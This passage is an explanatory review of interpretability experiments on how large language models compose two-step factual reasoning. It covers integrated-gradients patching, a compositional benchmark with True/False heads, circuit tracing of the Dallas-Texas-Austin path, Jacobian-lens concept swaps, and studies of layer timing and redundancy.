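The estimate is exact only if M changes at a constant rate between a and a′. Suppose a head feeds a neuron that stays at zero until a exceeds 1, so that M = max(0, a − 1). Patching a from 0 to 3 raises M by 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A more accurate version, based on integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between a and a′. At 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75, the gradients are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying their average, 2/3, by the change in a, 3, gives the correct effect of 2.

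Researchers can check the estimates by patching the highest-ranked components exactly, along with a random sample of the others. If 100 randomly chosen low-ranked heads all have little effect, up to about 3% of the low-ranked heads could still matter, or around 90 heads in Vicuna-33B. Even perfect estimates would have the weaknesses of single patches, so a dormant backup head would still look irrelevant.

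### Generalized Associative Recall

Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used the integrated-gradients version on Vicuna-33B in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*. Their benchmark, Generalized Associative Recall, combines a lookup in the prompt with general knowledge. If the prompt states that John has an apple and Mary has a dog, the model should complete "So Mary has a kind of" with *animal*. Harder versions also require knowledge for the lookup. For example, a prompt might name Frida Kahlo and then ask about "the artist". Others negate the statement or ask whether a completed statement is true. The benchmark has 384 tasks, and every prompt includes one worked example.

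GPT-4 averaged 71.5%, but even its accuracy fell below 40% when a task needed knowledge for both steps and contained a negation. The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores can't be used to judge current models.

Ni and colleagues also compared accuracy on the hardest combinations with accuracy on simpler tasks that use the same knowledge and skills. They report a gap of 43% for Vicuna-7B, 44% for Vicuna-33B and 50% for Llama-3-70B, and infer a fundamental deficiency that grows with scale. But GPT-4's gap was also 43%, and the two Vicuna models differ by only one point. Even a model with no difficulty combining skills would show some gap. If it gets each of two parts right 80% of the time, independently, it will get both right only 64% of the time.

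Ni and colleagues looked for circuits by choosing eight tasks that Vicuna-33B did well and working backwards from its answers. Several parts recurred across tasks. Two "True" heads (14.18 and 14.46, where the first number is the layer) are active on true statements, and two "False" heads (15.51 and 14.0) on false ones. In the tasks that ask for a missing word, the True heads are active on the worked example, and other heads carry their signal to the question. The heads that fetch the final answer vary with the relation, so the model seems to combine shared parts with parts for particular kinds of knowledge. But they compared the circuits by inspection, left out minor branches, and gave no overlap score to compare with that of random sets of heads.

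They then intervened on the heads' attention. A strong intervention made each head attend only to the correct position. Applying this to several types of head together raised Vicuna-33B's accuracy to about the level of Llama-3-70B, and above it on negated completions. A weak intervention, which used the attention weights of whichever other head in the model came closest to the desired pattern, helped less. They also tested three true-or-false tasks, activating the True heads and disabling the False heads when the correct answer was yes, and doing the reverse when it was no. Accuracy rose by 17% in Vicuna-7B, 14% in Vicuna-13B and 6% in Vicuna-33B, which already did well.

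These results show that the heads can steer the answer, but they are weaker evidence that the model normally relies on them, because the experimenters used the correct answer to decide what each head should do. The weak intervention has a milder form of the same problem, because choosing the best-matching head among thousands requires knowing where the right item is, although Ni and colleagues say that the intervention adds no information from outside the model. A better test would insert the four heads' outputs from a true statement into the run on a false one and check whether the answer changes to yes.

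### Replacing Texas with California

In a two-step factual question, the intermediate fact appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so researchers can replace it and predict a specific new answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

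They first used circuit tracing to form a hypothesis. They trained a more readable network to stand in for the model's MLPs. Its 30 million features each respond to few inputs and often match a recognizable concept. For each prompt, they kept the model's own attention patterns and added error terms to correct for differences between the stand-in's activations and the real ones. They could then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The resulting graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin.

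The graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model gave other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. Some replacement features for places other than US states worked only at greater strength.

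The Dallas example was chosen from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they estimate that even those cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Circuit tracing also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. This is a serious gap for studies of composition, because attention heads do the lookup in small networks such as Exoo and colleagues'.

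### Success rates over many questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, repeats this kind of swap on a larger scale. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which assigns each token a direction in each layer's activations. Moving along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token, now or later. The lens uses the same kind of approximation as attribution patching, but averages it over 1,000 ordinary prompts.

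To replace *spider* with *ant*, the researchers swap the amounts of the two directions in the activation. An activation with 3 units of *spider* and 0.5 of *ant* ends up with 0.5 of *spider* and 3 of *ant*, and everything outside those two directions stays the same. When the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, this swap changed its answer from 8 to 6.

| What they swapped | Model | Predicted answer came first |
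|---|---|---|
| Intermediate concept, 50 two-step prompts | Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Intermediate concept, 50 two-step prompts | Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Intermediate concept, 50 two-step prompts | Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| A named concept, 192 trials with 16 different questions | Sonnet 4.5 | 40% |
| The same, at double strength | Sonnet 4.5 | 53% |

The predicted answer had to score higher than every other token, so very few of these successes are due to chance. The researchers also did not fit the directions to the two-step prompts. Such fitting is a source of accidental successes in distributed alignment search.

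Another possibility was that the *spider* direction already contained some of the answer, 8. In that case, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

The failures are harder to interpret because the model may have used a shortcut, the concept may have had other representations, or a direction for a single token may have captured it badly. A success rate of 70% therefore does not mean that Sonnet 4.5 answers 70% of such questions in two steps.

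The experiment with the lowest success rate may be the most relevant to composition, because it tests whether several operations can use the same representation, as modular composition would require. After the researchers replaced *France* with *China*, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and least reliably for number words, and they failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The model may handle small numbers by another route, or the lens may miss how the model represents them.

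Ablating the ten strongest lens directions at each position, across a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near perfect to near zero, while changing most predictions on ordinary text much less. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice answering still worked, but translation, summarization and trivia answering also got worse, so the directions evidently matter for much more than joining two facts.

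### When the second step begins

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) looks for the layers in which the second step uses the intermediate entity. It inserts the correct entity at different layers, at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" a person. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, the second step starts using the entity in the middle layers, so inserting it later has no effect. Blocking attention to that position from layer 24 onward leaves the answers intact, because the model has already taken the information it uses from there.

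This helps to explain a common failure after fine-tuning, in which the model can state a new fact but the second step still reads the old entity. Models edited by fine-tuning or by a method called CaKE answered with the intermediate entity in 25–56% of their errors on such questions, for example "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state. Writing the new entity into the activations in the form that the second step reads repaired the composition. Putting the old entity back into these repaired models reduced the rate of correct composition from 51–53% to 12–31%. Wang, Yue and colleagues' small transformers had a related problem because a fact stored in the lower layers was not available to the upper layers that needed it.

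*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that information about a later step can become readable before information about an earlier one. It proposes that the accumulated context can retrieve the later fact directly. Its interventions suggest that this route affects the answer more in weaker models and in questions with more steps.

That does not contradict the swap results, because information can be present before the model uses it. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) measures the difference in simple one-step prompts. At the final position, the relation (such as "capital of") begins to control the output in the middle layers, and the entity does so only in late layers. A layer identified by reading activations is therefore only a candidate for where the model uses the information. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) places the transition between steps at layer 5 of a model trained for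 the study, using the logit lens, which applies the final output matrix to earlier layers. Confirming that layer would require finding the depth at which replacing the intermediate entity stops changing the answer.

Redundancy makes it even harder to identify a single location. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found alternative paths for recalling the same fact in 80.1% of cases in a LLaMA model and 82.7% in a Qwen model. Yet more than 94% of correct answers were disrupted by overriding the representation where the attribute computation ends and those in the layers after it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Replacing the result on which the paths converge is therefore more informative than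 ablating a single path.

### How much remains unexplained

No single percentage describes how much of a large model these methods explain. The directions in the Jacobian lens account for at most about 10% of the variance in a layer's activations, but variance is a poor measure of importance. In a test with 90 two-step prompts, researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part carried roughly 10–15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens part at its normal value.

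Even so, these accounts cover only one intermediate concept in short questions. They do not describe how the model recognizes the question, retrieves each fact or chooses between a shortcut and the longer route. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it has shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It made this change partly because it needs to investigate misbehaviour in current models. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

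Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, where he proposes as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, it will be easier to choose what to ablate or swap, but researchers will still need to test whether a readable neuron has a causal role. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe preliminary work on a refined Jacobian lens that finds intermediate concepts more reliably.

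### Which claims researchers have tested

The claim about use has the best support at this scale. Replacing an intermediate concept often changes a large model's answer as predicted, so the model relies on that concept in at least some two-step questions. The evidence for claims about function is narrower, because the swaps show what information a representation carries and that later computations can use it, but seldom identify the components that perform each step. The proposal about True and False heads is more specific, but its test is less independent.

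Researchers have hardly tested claims about how these mechanisms form in large models. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* comes closest, because its repair changes how a model stores a new fact and the paper then tests whether the model can combine that fact with others. But the model already had a working second step, so the experiment can't show how pretraining produced one. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are not matched closely enough to test the claim about differences between models. Their swap rates were 54% and 70%, and with 50 prompts even that difference could be due to chance.
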